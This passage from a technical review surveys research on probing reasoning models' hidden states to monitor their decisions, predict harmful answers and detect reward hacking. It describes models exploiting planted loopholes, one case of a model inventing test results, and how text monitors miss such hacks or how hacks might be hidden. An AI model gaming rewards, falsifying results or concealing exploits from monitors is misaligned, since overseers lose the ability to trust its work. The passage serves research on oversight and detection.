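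On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers predicted the final choice well from the beginning of the trace, while the text monitor matched them only later. One question asked what the term "New World Order" meant. R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe gave the eventual answer a probability above 90% from the first step. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually.

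The researchers measured the difference in how fast the two methods' accuracy rose along the trace. A value near zero means the probe and the monitor improved at the same rate. A large value means the monitor's accuracy was still rising after the probe's had levelled off.

| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
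| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

On the hard questions, the gap almost disappears for R1 but only halves for GPT-OSS. The probe transferred less well to GPQA-Diamond for GPT-OSS (51% average accuracy) than for R1 (68%), but that can't fully explain the difference, because forced answers show the same pattern and don't use the probe.

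The monitor's instructions also contribute to the gap. They told Gemini that giving no answer was better than guessing too early, so the comparison shows when the text reveals a choice, not how early a capable reader could guess it. The comparison is still useful for oversight, because a monitor that waits for the text to reveal a decision may detect it long after the model made it.

Smaller models settled on an answer later. On MMLU-Redux, the probe for the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled version of R1 started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace. The probe also outperformed forced answers in the distilled models. Their odd scores without a trace had already raised the suspicion that interrupting these models distorts the answer, and this result supports it.

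### Backtracking and shifts in the probe

If a model writes "wait, that's wrong" when it has been sure all along, the stated doubt does not reflect real uncertainty. Boppana and colleagues had Gemini mark every step that showed backtracking, reconsideration or sudden insight. They then separated out the traces in which the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90% throughout, which were 215 of R1's 522 MMLU-Redux traces and 124 of GPT-OSS's 514.

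| Marked changes of course per step | Confident throughout | Other traces |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.020 | 0.045 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.053 | 0.096 |

The paper's abstract says such changes occur "almost exclusively" in traces where the probe shows large shifts, but the measured difference is about a factor of two. The comparison is between traces for different questions, so question difficulty could explain the difference.

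In individual traces, the probe's output can closely match the model's written reasoning. On a question about Python, R1 first reasoned from version 2 syntax, and the probe's confidence in that answer rose to 90%. At step 38, R1 considered version 3, identified the difference and changed its answer, and the probe's output changed with it.

Shifts in the probe's leading answer were not, in general, linked to changes of course in the written reasoning. The researchers looked for shifts of at least 20 points and checked whether a change of course followed within ten steps. For R1, reconsiderations were twice as common after a shift on MMLU-Redux, but not on GPQA-Diamond. The patterns for GPT-OSS differed from both, and changing the window or the threshold altered the results substantially. A jump in the probe's output therefore can't be relied on in a monitor to mark the sentence where the model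 wrote about changing its mind.

### Saving tokens with the coming answer

The attention probe predicts an answer and gives a confidence in it, so a system can stop the trace early and use the probe's answer. Boppana and colleagues report token savings of up to 80% on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond with similar accuracy. For R1, they report that stopping at 95% confidence on MMLU-Redux saved 68% of the tokens and stopping at 80% confidence on GPQA-Diamond saved 50%, with 97% of the original accuracy retained in each case.

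Much of the saving on MMLU-Redux probably doesn't require a probe, because forced answers were already accurate at the start of the trace. The GPQA-Diamond result is more impressive, since the model needed its reasoning there and the probe had not been trained on those questions. R1's probe remained well calibrated on them, while GPT-OSS's became overconfident.

### Answers readable before any reasoning

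A probe can sometimes predict a model's answer before the reasoning trace begins. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested five chat models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on yes-or-no tasks. They took the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, just before the reasoning, and averaged it separately over questions the model went on to answer "yes" and those it went on to answer "no". The probe measures how closely a new hidden state aligns with the difference between the two averages.

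The AUROC was above 0.9 in 14 of 15 cases on three of the tasks, which involved spotting anachronisms, judging social behaviour and judging whether statements about sport were plausible. It ranged from 0.69 to 0.88 on the fourth, logical deduction. Reasoning also raised accuracy most on that task, which suggests that the models worked out more of the answer in the trace.

Cox and colleagues then added the direction to the hidden states while the model was writing. This often flipped the answer, and more often than adding a random direction of the same size. In one case the model falsely claimed that Lionel Messi is a basketball player to justify its new answer. In others the reasoning stayed correct but the conclusion contradicted it. However, the researchers kept adding the direction while the model wrote its final answer, so it may have caused some of the flips by changing the answer directly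 rather than through the reasoning.

A probe can detect a model's strong early leaning toward an answer, but contrary text can still change that answer. On the anachronism task, the probe's AUROC was at least 0.988 for every model. Yet when the researchers replaced the model's reasoning with a version that implied the opposite answer, between 52% and 78% of the answers changed.

In GPT-OSS 20B, the one reasoning model tested, the probes did considerably worse on every task except anachronisms, and adding the direction had a negligible effect.

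### Reading the next word instead of the decision

A model reasoning about several options names them, and just before it writes a name, its hidden state must contain the information needed to produce that name. A probe that seems to predict the final decision may therefore only be predicting the next word. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) separated the two by looking at tokens just before the model named a wrong option. They trained one probe to predict that option and another to predict the final answer from the same hidden states.

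The study used synthetic logic puzzles and kept only traces that ended in the right answer. Each test position came before the trace first mentioned that answer.

| Model | Next option named (chance) | Final answer (chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 96.6% (23.4%) | 22.1% (18.6%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.7% (24.4%) | 24.0% (19.2%) |

The final answer became readable only when the model was about to write it. In Qwen3.5-4B, the probe's accuracy was 18% sixteen tokens before the answer first appeared in the conclusion, 39% four tokens before and 86% one token before. It fell back to 39% two tokens after the answer. The model could equally have been preparing its next word as usual, even though the rise would look like a sudden decision on a trajectory.

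Han and colleagues also swapped hidden states within a trace, replacing the state just before the model named a wrong option with one from just before it named a different option. The model then named the different option 70% of the time, but its final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without a swap. The test was exploratory, but it fits the view that these hidden states are much more closely related to the option the model is about to name than to its final answer.

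The puzzle results have limited implications for *Reasoning Theater*, for two reasons. First, a probe at the end of the prompt performed at chance, so the puzzles probably can't be answered without working through them, and there may have been no early decision to find. Second, the probes read one token at a time, like the linear probes that failed on R1. They could detect an artificial answer signal that the researchers added to the hidden states, but a natural signal might take a different form.

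A second experiment was closer to the *Reasoning Theater* setup, using an attention probe over the whole prefix as the reasoning model Qwen3-8B answered MMLU questions. This time the final answer was much easier to read than the next option. At one layer, the probe for the final answer scored 63 points higher than always guessing the most common letter, while the probe for the next option scored 23 points higher. The final answer was readable before the trace had mentioned any option, with a lead of 40 points. On the 102 questions the model got wrong, the probe picked the model's answer 80% of the time and the correct answer 12% of the time.

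The words the model is about to write therefore can't explain all the early readings on MMLU. Nobody yet knows why the two experiments gave different results, because the model, task, probe and positions all changed together. An attempt to vary them separately failed when some of the probes did not train properly. The simplest safeguard is to train a second probe to predict the next option the model names, and check that the final answer is still readable where it differs from that option.

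### Recognising hard questions

The main alternative explanation for what correctness probes detect is again the difficulty of the question. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, tested this on logic puzzles with the answers True, False or Unknown. The model was Ouro-RLTT, which has 2.6 billion parameters and runs each token through the same 48 layers four times.

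Kirin first had to make sure that the probe was forecasting rather than detecting an answer already in the trace. In earlier tests, the probe had read everything up to the line with the final answer, but in one set of puzzles 56% of usable traces already contained the correct conclusion by then. The new probe read the average hidden states over the prompt and the first 48 tokens of reasoning, and the test excluded traces that already contained an answer by that point. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token confidence.

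For a second set of 1,164 questions, the baseline also included question difficulty, measured by features such as prompt length and the number of steps in the proof.

| Input | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Token confidence | 0.530 |
| Token confidence and question features | 0.681 |
| Hidden states | 0.683 |
| All of these together | 0.734 |

The question features did almost as well as the hidden states. Adding the hidden states to them raised the AUROC by 0.053 (95% interval −0.006 to 0.109), compared with 0.153 when the baseline contained only token confidence. The question features had an unfair advantage because they included which option was correct, information a working monitor would not have.

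Difficulty can't explain all of the probe's performance, though. Kirin also compared a right and a wrong attempt at the same question. The probe gave the right attempt the higher score in 74% of 73 pairs (interval 64% to 83%), compared with 52% for token confidence and the question features. Zhang and colleagues' pooled scores don't provide this kind of within-problem evidence.

The probe may be detecting that the model is about to answer too soon. In 78% of such pairs, the answer came earlier in the wrong attempt than in the right one. The probe chose correctly in 76% of those pairs but in only 52% of the rest. If the probe is detecting haste, it would not help catch errors that follow long, careful reasoning.

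The visible text contained much the same information. A simple classifier based on word frequencies in the prompt and the same 48 tokens picked the correct attempt in 75% of the pairs. The probe scored only 53% on GSM8K and 57% on another version of the model, and both intervals included chance.

Kirin also tested whether the early probe helps a system decide which answers to withhold. Once four attempts at a question had finished, the probe added nothing measurable to a baseline that used the question features and the attempts' agreement, length and token confidence. The probe's advantage is that its score is available after 48 tokens, long before there are finished answers to compare.

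## Turning a probe's score over time into a prediction

A probe that scores every token gives a monitor thousands of scores for a single trace. The monitor could use only the last score or pass the whole series to a second classifier. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues, 2026) compares these two options. Both use the same probe, which is necessary for a fair test of whether the shape of the series adds information.

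The study covers seven reasoning models: the 8-billion-parameter R1-Distill-Llama, four sizes of Qwen3 (4 to 32 billion parameters) and two sizes of Gemma 4 (12 and 31 billion). The probes predict either whether the model's answer will be harmful or whether its answer to a maths problem will be wrong.

### From hidden states to a trajectory

The method trains a separate probe on every second layer over much of the network, 12 to 14 layers in all. In each layer, a small network φ turns a token's hidden state h into 256 numbers. For each of these numbers, the probe keeps the highest value so far:

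u_t = max(φ(h₁), φ(h₂), …, φ(h_t)).

For each layer, cumulative max-pooling produces a vector u_t that holds the highest value each dimension has reached up to time t. The layer's score is s_t = w·u_t + b, as in an ordinary linear probe. A combining layer multiplies each layer's score by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability, so the researchers don't need to search for the best layer.

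The pooled numbers can only rise, but the score can still fall because some weights are negative. Suppose there is one layer with two numbers per token. The first responds to harmful content and has a weight of 2, the second responds to signs of refusal and has a weight of −3, and the constant is −0.5.

| Token | First number | Second number | Score from this token alone | Score after pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
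| 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.15 |

At token 5, the single-token score is back where it started. The pooled score still reflects both the harmful content and the refusal.

For the main experiments, the researchers trained the probes on labelled conversations from existing datasets, inserted into a fixed template, so they did not have to generate and label new traces for every model. The static probe's score is the last value of the trajectory.

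### Why single-token scores are hard to follow

In the real traces, the single-token score moved by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next, on a scale from 0 to 1. If a monitor acted on such a score, its decision would depend heavily on which token it read.

Single-token scores also predicted harmful answers poorly. Across 28 combinations of model and training data, the average AUROC was 0.720 for the last token alone, 0.913 for probes that averaged over all tokens and 0.925 for max-pooling. Averaging also gives a smooth trajectory, but each new token changes it less as the trace grows.

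An earlier version of *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* reported that averaging was nearly useless, and the abstract on the website of ICML, a machine-learning conference, still includes that claim. This result came from a rounding error. The averaging probe compares two numbers in the thousands that differ by about 1, but the 16-bit format used at first can only represent numbers of that size in steps of 8 to 16.

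Single-token scores are weak partly because of the training data. The last-token probes averaged 0.705 when trained on templates and 0.855 when trained on the model's own traces. Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, trained linear probes on the last token of each sentence in a trace to predict whether the answer would be safe. For one 7-billion-parameter model, the probes had F1 scores (which balance misses against false alarms) of 0.69 to 0.74 on three benchmarks, while the best text-based method on each scored 0.52 to 0.65. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) similarly found that a probe direction fitted at the last token of a text usually worked better there than when applied to every token.

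The order of pooling and scoring matters too. In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) trained probes on the last token of a prompt, then applied them to every token and took the highest score. This flagged every jailbreak (a prompt that disguises a harmful request), but also every prompt in a set of safe prompts that resemble harmful requests. Chrabąszcz and colleagues pool before scoring and train the probe with the pooling in place, so it can learn to offset early signs of harm with later signs of refusal.

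Averaging can dilute a short harmful passage in a long text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses several learned scores, takes the maximum of each over all tokens, and adds the maxima.

### Six groups of features

The second classifier doesn't receive the trajectory itself. It receives 55 features calculated from the probe's scores over the prompt and the reasoning trace.

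| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Level | Average, highest and last score; share of tokens above 0.8 |
| Trend | Slope; curvature; largest fall from a peak; variance of token-to-token changes |
| Phases | Average score in each third of the trace, and the differences between them |
| Boundary | Jump from the last prompt token to the first trace token |
| Peaks and runs | Number of peaks; longest run above 0.7; how often the score crosses its own average |
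| Landmarks | Position of the highest score; average over the trace divided by average over the prompt |

In the five-token example, the pooled trajectory's highest score is 0.90, its last score is 0.15 and its largest fall is 0.75. The trajectory crosses its average of 0.49 twice.

A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, makes a prediction from the features. These include the last score, so the classifier uses both the trajectory's shape and its final value. Its gain over the static probe therefore reflects all the features, including simple measures of how high the scores are.

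### Gains where the static probe is weak

For harmful answers, the researchers used four safety datasets: WildGuardMix, Aegis, BeaverTails and ToxicChat. They trained a probe on each dataset and tested it on all four, which gives 112 comparisons across the seven models. They trained the trajectory classifier on the training portion of the same dataset as its probe.

| AUROC of static probe | Comparisons | Average gain | Improved | Significantly better | Significantly worse |
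|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.70 | 34 | 0.217 | 34 | 30 | 0 |
| 0.70 to 0.80 | 29 | 0.068 | 27 | 22 | 0 |
| 0.80 or above | 49 | 0.000 | 28 | 17 | 14 |

The study's headline gain of 0.217 applies to the 34 comparisons where the static probe did worst. Over all 112 comparisons, the average gain is about 0.08. Where the static probe was already good, using the trajectory was about as likely to hurt as to help.

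This pattern is partly arithmetic. A classifier with an AUROC of 0.80 on every dataset would gain 0.30 where the static probe scored 0.50 and lose 0.10 where it scored 0.90. The real classifier was fairly close to this. When the researchers trained it on WildGuardMix and tested it on Aegis, its AUROC ranged only from 0.786 to 0.863 across the seven models, while the static probe's ranged from 0.307 to 0.875.

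Such consistency would still be useful in a monitor, because an operator without labelled examples from a new setting can't tell whether the static probe works there.

### Extra labels and a reversed score

The Aegis results also include a version of the classifier trained on Aegis itself, while the probe remained the one trained on WildGuardMix.

| Model | Static probe | Classifier trained on WildGuardMix | Classifier trained on Aegis |
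|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.734 | 0.816 | 0.846 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.875 | 0.863 | 0.932 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.789 | 0.803 | 0.867 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.726 | 0.810 | 0.894 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.720 | 0.786 | 0.900 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.307 | 0.802 | 0.933 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.462 | 0.835 | 0.907 |

The last column is not a fair test of the trajectory's shape, because that classifier was trained on labelled examples from Aegis and the static probe was not. A fairer baseline would be the static probe retrained on Aegis, or at least a classifier fitted to the probe's final score alone.

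Gemma-4-12B's static score of 0.307 is also misleading because it is below chance, and reversing the probe's sign would raise it to 0.693. The same change would raise Gemma-4-31B's score to 0.538. Reversing both would reduce the average gain of the WildGuardMix-trained classifier on Aegis from 0.157 to 0.091.

However, an operator would need labelled Aegis examples to know that the sign was wrong. The Gemma-4-12B probe had an AUROC of 0.862 on the WildGuardMix test set, so training on that dataset should not have led the classifier to reverse the sign. The classifier still reached 0.802 on Aegis, so it must have used information that was more predictive than the final score. One possible explanation is that the pooled score stays high after a plainly harmful prompt even when the model refuses. A classifier that also has the scores from the prompt could correct for this.

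The two methods learn from different labels even when both use WildGuardMix. The static probe's labels, which come from the template data, mark whether a conversation in the dataset is harmful. The trajectory classifier's labels mark whether the tested model's own answer was harmful, which is what the classifier has to predict.

This difference accounts for most of the gain on familiar data. On the WildGuardMix test set, the static probe averaged 0.918 and the trajectory classifier 0.964. A static probe trained on labelled traces and answers from the tested model averaged 0.960 without using the trajectory. That probe might transfer less well to Aegis, so the comparison doesn't explain the gains on unfamiliar data.

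Another experiment gives better evidence that the trajectory's shape matters. The researchers replaced their 55 features with catch22, a public collection of 22 general-purpose measures for time series. On Aegis, catch22 outperformed the original features for five models and roughly matched them for the other two. The standard version of catch22 ignores the average and spread of a series, so if the researchers used it unchanged, the classifier had almost no direct information about the score's level and had to rely on the pattern of rises and falls. A small convolutional network that reads the trajectory directly, much as NeuralConf reads token confidence, matched the original features or did slightly worse.

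Doda also found that a sequence can help without labels from the target data. Doda fitted one statistical model to the sequences of hidden states from ordinary harmful prompts and another to those from harmless prompts, then checked which model fitted a new prompt better. Across three chat models, this method caught 97 to 98% of jailbreaks, versus 64 to 87% for the last-token probe. It wrongly flagged 6 to 15% of the safe but suspicious-looking prompts, versus 23 to 36% for the probe. But the method reads the hidden states themselves rather than a probe's scores, so some of its advantage may come from having more information at each token.

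### Where the score settles and how much it moves

Chrabąszcz and colleagues used SHAP values to estimate how much each feature contributes to a prediction. The ten most important features for predicting harmful answers did not overlap with the ten for maths errors.

For harmful answers, the important features describe the score near the end of the trace, including the last score, its ratio to the highest score, and the average over the final third. The last score is the static probe's output, so this result suggests that the final value matters more than the shape of the trajectory.

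For maths errors, the important features mostly measure volatility, such as how often the score crosses its own average and how much its token-to-token changes vary. The researchers describe the trajectories of wrong answers as erratic.

The two tasks also differ in how much of the trace the classifier needs. The table gives its average AUROC over the seven models.

| Part of the trace used | Harmful answers | Maths errors |
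|---|---|---|
| First 5% | 0.906 | 0.857 |
| First 25% | 0.914 | 0.828 |
| First 50% | 0.931 | 0.830 |
| Whole trace | 0.944 | 0.842 |
| First 50 tokens | 0.888 | 0.777 |
| First 500 tokens | 0.938 | 0.809 |
| First 4,000 tokens | 0.944 | 0.831 |

Predictions of harmful answers improve with more of the trace, but most of the information is present at the start, and some of it is probably in the prompt. *REACT* (2026) tested probes for unsafe traces in two distilled models. At the third token of the trace, their AUROC was 0.082 to 0.085 higher than at the end of the prompt, but only 0.027 to 0.034 higher than at the marker that opens the reasoning.

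The probe's scores over the first 5% of the trace predict maths errors as well as its scores over the whole trace. At the median length of 799 tokens, that is only 40 tokens, hardly enough for much of the calculation to have gone wrong. The classifier also has the probe's scores from the prompt, so it may largely be recognising hard questions. Measuring AUROC within each problem would test this.

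Trace length is another possible explanation. A deployed monitor doesn't know when it has reached 5% of an unfinished trace, but in this experiment the researchers did. The first 5% of a long trace is longer than the first 5% of a short one, so the total length can be calculated from it. A limit of 50 tokens removes nearly all of this information, and the AUROC for maths errors then falls to 0.777, even though 50 tokens is more than 5% of the trace in over half of the cases.

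Chrabąszcz and colleagues conclude instead that the useful signal is in the long traces. They argue that length can't be leaking into the features, because they removed the token count and because the static probe also did worse under a token limit. But some of the remaining features still count tokens, such as the longest run above 0.7. Cumulative max-pooling can also depend on length, for the same reason as DeepConf's lowest group confidence. The static probe could therefore pick up length too, so its decline under the token limit doesn't rule out a length effect.

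The harmfulness traces varied much less in length, with half of them between 448 and 719 tokens, so length is less of a concern. But it is unclear how well the results would carry over to much longer traces. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short inputs often fail on long ones.

### New categories and new datasets in maths

The researchers trained the maths probes on ProcessBench, a set of worked solutions with marked errors. To check whether the trajectory features generalise, they trained the classifier on six of the seven subject categories in MATH and tested it on the seventh, holding out each category in turn.

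| Model | Static probe | Trajectory classifier |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.753 | 0.719 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.726 | 0.751 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.713 | 0.743 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.713 | 0.763 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.704 | 0.770 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.748 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.651 | 0.788 |

Six of the seven models improved, and the average gain across all seven was 0.063. Only eight of the 49 comparisons were significant after correction for multiple testing, and seven of those came from Gemma-4-12B. For the more accurate models, some categories contained only six to eight errors to predict.

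The trajectory classifier again had an advantage in its training labels, because it learned from other MATH problems while the static probe learned only from ProcessBench. When the researchers removed this advantage by testing the classifier on a dataset it had not trained on, the gain disappeared for the five Qwen and Llama models. On GSM8K, the classifier did substantially worse than the static probe for these models. Gemma-4-31B still improved on both GSM8K and MATH, and Gemma-4-12B improved on GSM8K.

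An earlier draft reported gains of up to about 0.17 on GSM8K. The classifier was trained and tested on different parts of the same test set, and the draft reported the best of three classifiers in each case. Correcting these two choices reversed the result.

A related method also shows no clear advantage for a time series. Herrmann (2026) tracked how closely a model's hidden states matched a set of personality-related directions as it wrote. In four open models, features of these series predicted whether answers to MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, were correct about as well as simple measurements of the hidden states did.

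### Harmful answers after safe-looking traces

Probes would be most valuable where reading the trace fails. In 3 to 12% of cases, depending on the model and dataset, the trace looked safe but the answer was harmful. Chrabąszcz and colleagues also asked three language models to predict from the traces alone whether the answer would be harmful. On the WildGuardMix test set, these text monitors averaged AUROCs of 0.766 to 0.822, well below the static probe, though the probe also had the prompt.

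The researchers collected 508 harmful answers that followed safe-looking traces and set each method's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5% of safe answers. The static probe caught 38.4% of the harmful answers and the trajectory classifier 42.1%. The classifier did better in six of eight combinations of model and dataset, but the overall difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.22).

These cases are not necessarily deceptive. An automated classifier, WildGuard, labelled both the traces and the answers, and some of its labels may be wrong. In one example, a user asked for ideas for a prank call. The model planned in its trace to suggest only harmless pranks, but in its answer it suggested pretending to be a stranded hiker. WildGuard rated the trace safe and the answer harmful, though the answer looks more like poor judgement than a concealed plan.

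## Detecting reward hacking from how early the reward is secured

The probes for harmful answers were trained on labelled examples of harm. Labelled examples of reward hacking are harder to get, because a model may find a loophole its developers don't know about and still write an ordinary-looking trace. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) proposed a test that doesn't need such examples. A loophole usually takes less work than the task, so a model that uses one should be able to collect the reward from a short prefix of its trace, while a model that solves the problem should need most of the trace.

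### How TRACE scores a trace

The method, TRACE (Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation), takes forced answers at several points in a finished trace and scores them with the grader from training. Plotting the average reward against the share of the trace kept gives a curve, and the area under it is the TRACE score. (This area is the "AUC" in the name, and it is unrelated to AUROC.) If the cuts are at shares f₀, f₁, f₂ and so on, and the average rewards there are r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, then

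score = (f₁ − f₀)(r₀ + r₁)/2 + (f₂ − f₁)(r₁ + r₂)/2 + …

Here are two invented traces that both end with the full reward.

| Share of the trace kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | TRACE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model using a loophole | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.925 |
| Model solving the problem | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.30 |

In the first row, the average rewards between neighbouring cuts are 0.75, 0.95, 1 and 1. Each stretch covers a quarter of the trace, so the area is 3.7/4, or 0.925. In the second row, the averages are 0.05, 0.15, 0.3 and 0.7, so the area is 0.30.

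In the maths experiments, Wang and colleagues sampled five answers at each cut and measured the share that earned the reward. In the coding experiments, they generated one program per cut and measured the share of tests it passed. The method needs the flawed grader from training, since an answer that only exploits the flaw would earn nothing from a correct grader.

The final reward doesn't distinguish the two invented traces, but the area does, and so does the reward at the first cut, which is 0.6 for one trace and 0 for the other. Wang and colleagues don't report whether the whole area works better than a single forced answer before any reasoning.

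TRACE is also the name of an unrelated benchmark of 517 coding trajectories, which tests whether language models can spot reward hacks by reading the trajectories (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026, *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*).

### Planted loopholes in maths and code

To get reward hacking they could verify, Wang and colleagues planted four loopholes.

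| | Loophole in the prompt | Loophole in the grader |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | The right answer appears before the question, disguised as a problem number | Any negative number counts as correct |
| Code | The prompt includes a working solution, tells the model not to use it and asks it to admit any cheating | Any program containing the word "else" passes |

They then trained small chat models of up to 14 billion parameters by reinforcement learning. They counted a model as hacking once it earned more reward with the loophole than a copy trained without one.

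The resulting traces can show little sign of reward hacking. One problem asked how many carrots a horse could earn by moving around a chessboard, and the prompt began with the planted answer, written as "0." so that it looked like a question number. A 3-billion-parameter model calculated a net gain of 2 carrots, then concluded that the maximum was 0. Its trace never mentioned the number at the start of the prompt.

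The researchers labelled each response with a counterfactual test, so the labels don't depend on how suspicious a trace looks. The test changes one thing and checks whether the model still succeeds. For prompt loopholes, they replaced the right hint with a wrong one and counted the response as a hack if the model then failed. For grader loopholes, they regraded the same answer with the grader's flaw removed.

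TRACE also needs a threshold. Wang and colleagues used the average TRACE score of the model before reinforcement learning, which they took to represent normal effort on the easiest problems. If a trained model needs an even smaller share of its trace to secure the reward on harder problems, TRACE flags it. This threshold is rough, because some of the original model's honest responses must score above the average. It worked in these experiments partly because the scores of hacking models rose sharply during training, while those of honestly trained models stayed flat, or fell under one training method.

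### TRACE against text monitors

Wang and colleagues report that TRACE outperformed the Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct text monitor by over 65% in maths and the Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct text monitor by over 30% in coding.

Some tests of TRACE combined hacks from a hacking model with honest responses from a separately trained one, so a detector could have succeeded by telling the two models apart. The tests on a single 3-billion-parameter model avoid this problem. When every training question had a hint, TRACE reached an F1 score close to 1.0 in maths, while the text monitor levelled off near 0.7. In code, TRACE stayed at about 0.6 and the text monitor stayed below 0.1.

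In a harder test, only about a quarter of the maths training questions had hints, and all of those came from an Olympiad collection. TRACE still rose above 0.8 and beat the text monitor. Olympiad questions are presumably harder than the rest, which should have lowered their TRACE scores, so question difficulty is unlikely to explain this result.

The text monitors might have done better with different instructions. Models that exploited the negative-number loophole often reasoned normally and then added a minus sign. In one trace, n was 22 and the answer was −22. This mismatch is visible in the text, but the monitor was not instructed to compare the two values. Larger text monitors also did better, although the improvement from 14 to 72 billion parameters was small and stronger hacking models were harder to catch.

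TRACE is most useful when a loophole is simple enough to exploit without writing anything down. In another experiment, the researchers disguised the answer as a calculation of up to three steps, such as 3×3+3 instead of 12. Models took longer to learn to use these hints. The 72-billion-parameter text monitor caught the hacks that took more work, because models had to write out the calculation.

Models often state their reward hacking openly. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek on multi-step tasks with tools, and hacking rates ranged from 0% to 13.9%. In 72% of the hacking episodes, the trace contained an explicit rationale for the exploit. A text monitor still has to recognise that such a rationale describes an exploit. In one run, for example, DeepSeek-R1-Zero invented the test results of a machine-learning model and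 described this as "prioritizing producing a valid submission given time constraints". A method like TRACE could add most in the other 28% of episodes, which had no stated rationale.

Wang and colleagues also suggest using TRACE to discover unknown loopholes. They sorted responses into two clusters by TRACE score and gave examples from each to a language model, which identified the planted problem numbers. It failed when the text monitor had sorted the responses. However, the researchers had already told the language model in its instructions that hacking cases typically have hints at the beginning of the prompt. The experiment therefore shows that TRACE separated the two groups well, but not that it can uncover an unsuspected loophole.

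### When honest work secures the reward early

An early reward is evidence of cheating only if an honest solution would take longer. On easy questions, an honest solution may be just as quick, since a model can give the answer without writing any reasoning first, as DeepSeek-R1 seemed able to do on many MMLU-Redux questions.

The counterfactual labels make this problem worse for TRACE. An honest response is one where the model succeeds without the loophole, so honest responses tend to come from easier questions. This makes honest traces look more like hacks and probably lowers TRACE's detection score, whereas differences in difficulty could inflate a detector's score in many of the earlier studies.

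Overthinking raises the score too, because TRACE measures the share of the trace that comes after the reward is secured, not the amount of work needed to secure it. Suppose an honest model reaches its answer after 800 tokens, and forced answers earn no reward before that point and the full reward after it. If the trace ends at 1,000 tokens, the score is 0.20. If the model instead checks its work for another 4,000 tokens, the same solution scores 0.84.

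Wang and colleagues suggest measuring this effect by comparing the trained and original models on questions with no loophole, but they did not test the correction. Their experiments are also weak evidence of how serious the problem is, because they limited responses to 1,024 tokens in maths and 600 in code, while current reasoning models often write many thousands.

A model that already hacks before training causes the opposite problem by raising the threshold. Suppose its honest responses average 0.35, but a fifth of its responses copy a hint and score 0.90. The overall average, which sets the threshold, is then 0.46, so a later hack that scores 0.45 goes unnoticed. Wang and colleagues propose setting the threshold on a small set of questions known to have no loophole, or using a percentile instead of an average.

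The 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with the "else" loophole stopped writing a trace, so neither TRACE nor a text monitor could judge its reasoning. Wang and colleagues expect that penalising high TRACE scores in training would teach models to hide a hack until the end of the trace.

### Multiple choice and gradient fingerprints

Multiple-choice questions weaken the link between early reward and cheating because a guess can earn the reward. With five options, random guessing has an expected reward of 0.2 wherever the trace is cut off. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on such questions relied less on their traces.

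*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested TRACE on AR-LSAT, a set of multiple-choice logic questions from law-school entrance tests. TRACE had an F1 score of about 0.6, compared with about 0.4 for a 72-billion-parameter text monitor and about 0.8 for the paper's own method, GRIFT.

GRIFT computes the gradient of a trace in a few of the model's layers. This gradient describes how the weights in those layers would have to change to make the trace more likely. GRIFT compresses it into a short list of numbers, called a fingerprint, and sorts the fingerprints into two clusters. A stronger model inspects 16 examples from each cluster to decide which one contains the hacks. GRIFT therefore needs a few labelled examples, which TRACE does not. It produces one fingerprint for the whole trace and doesn't track when the reward became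 available.

The two methods also measured different things on AR-LSAT, where a hack meant a right answer with reasoning that GPT-5 judged faulty. If a model makes a mistake near the end of its reasoning and happens to choose the right option, its response fits this definition, but the model may not have been able to earn the reward early.

GRIFT also outperformed TRACE in the two settings with hints in the prompt. In code, GRIFT scored about 0.8 and TRACE scored about 0.6. Early in maths training, when hacking was still emerging, TRACE scored at most 0.53.

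F1 scores like these are hard to interpret when most responses are hacks. By step 300 of the coding experiment, 81% of responses were hacks. Flagging every response would catch every hack with a precision of 0.81, giving an F1 score of about 0.90, higher than either method's.

### Early reward and early confidence

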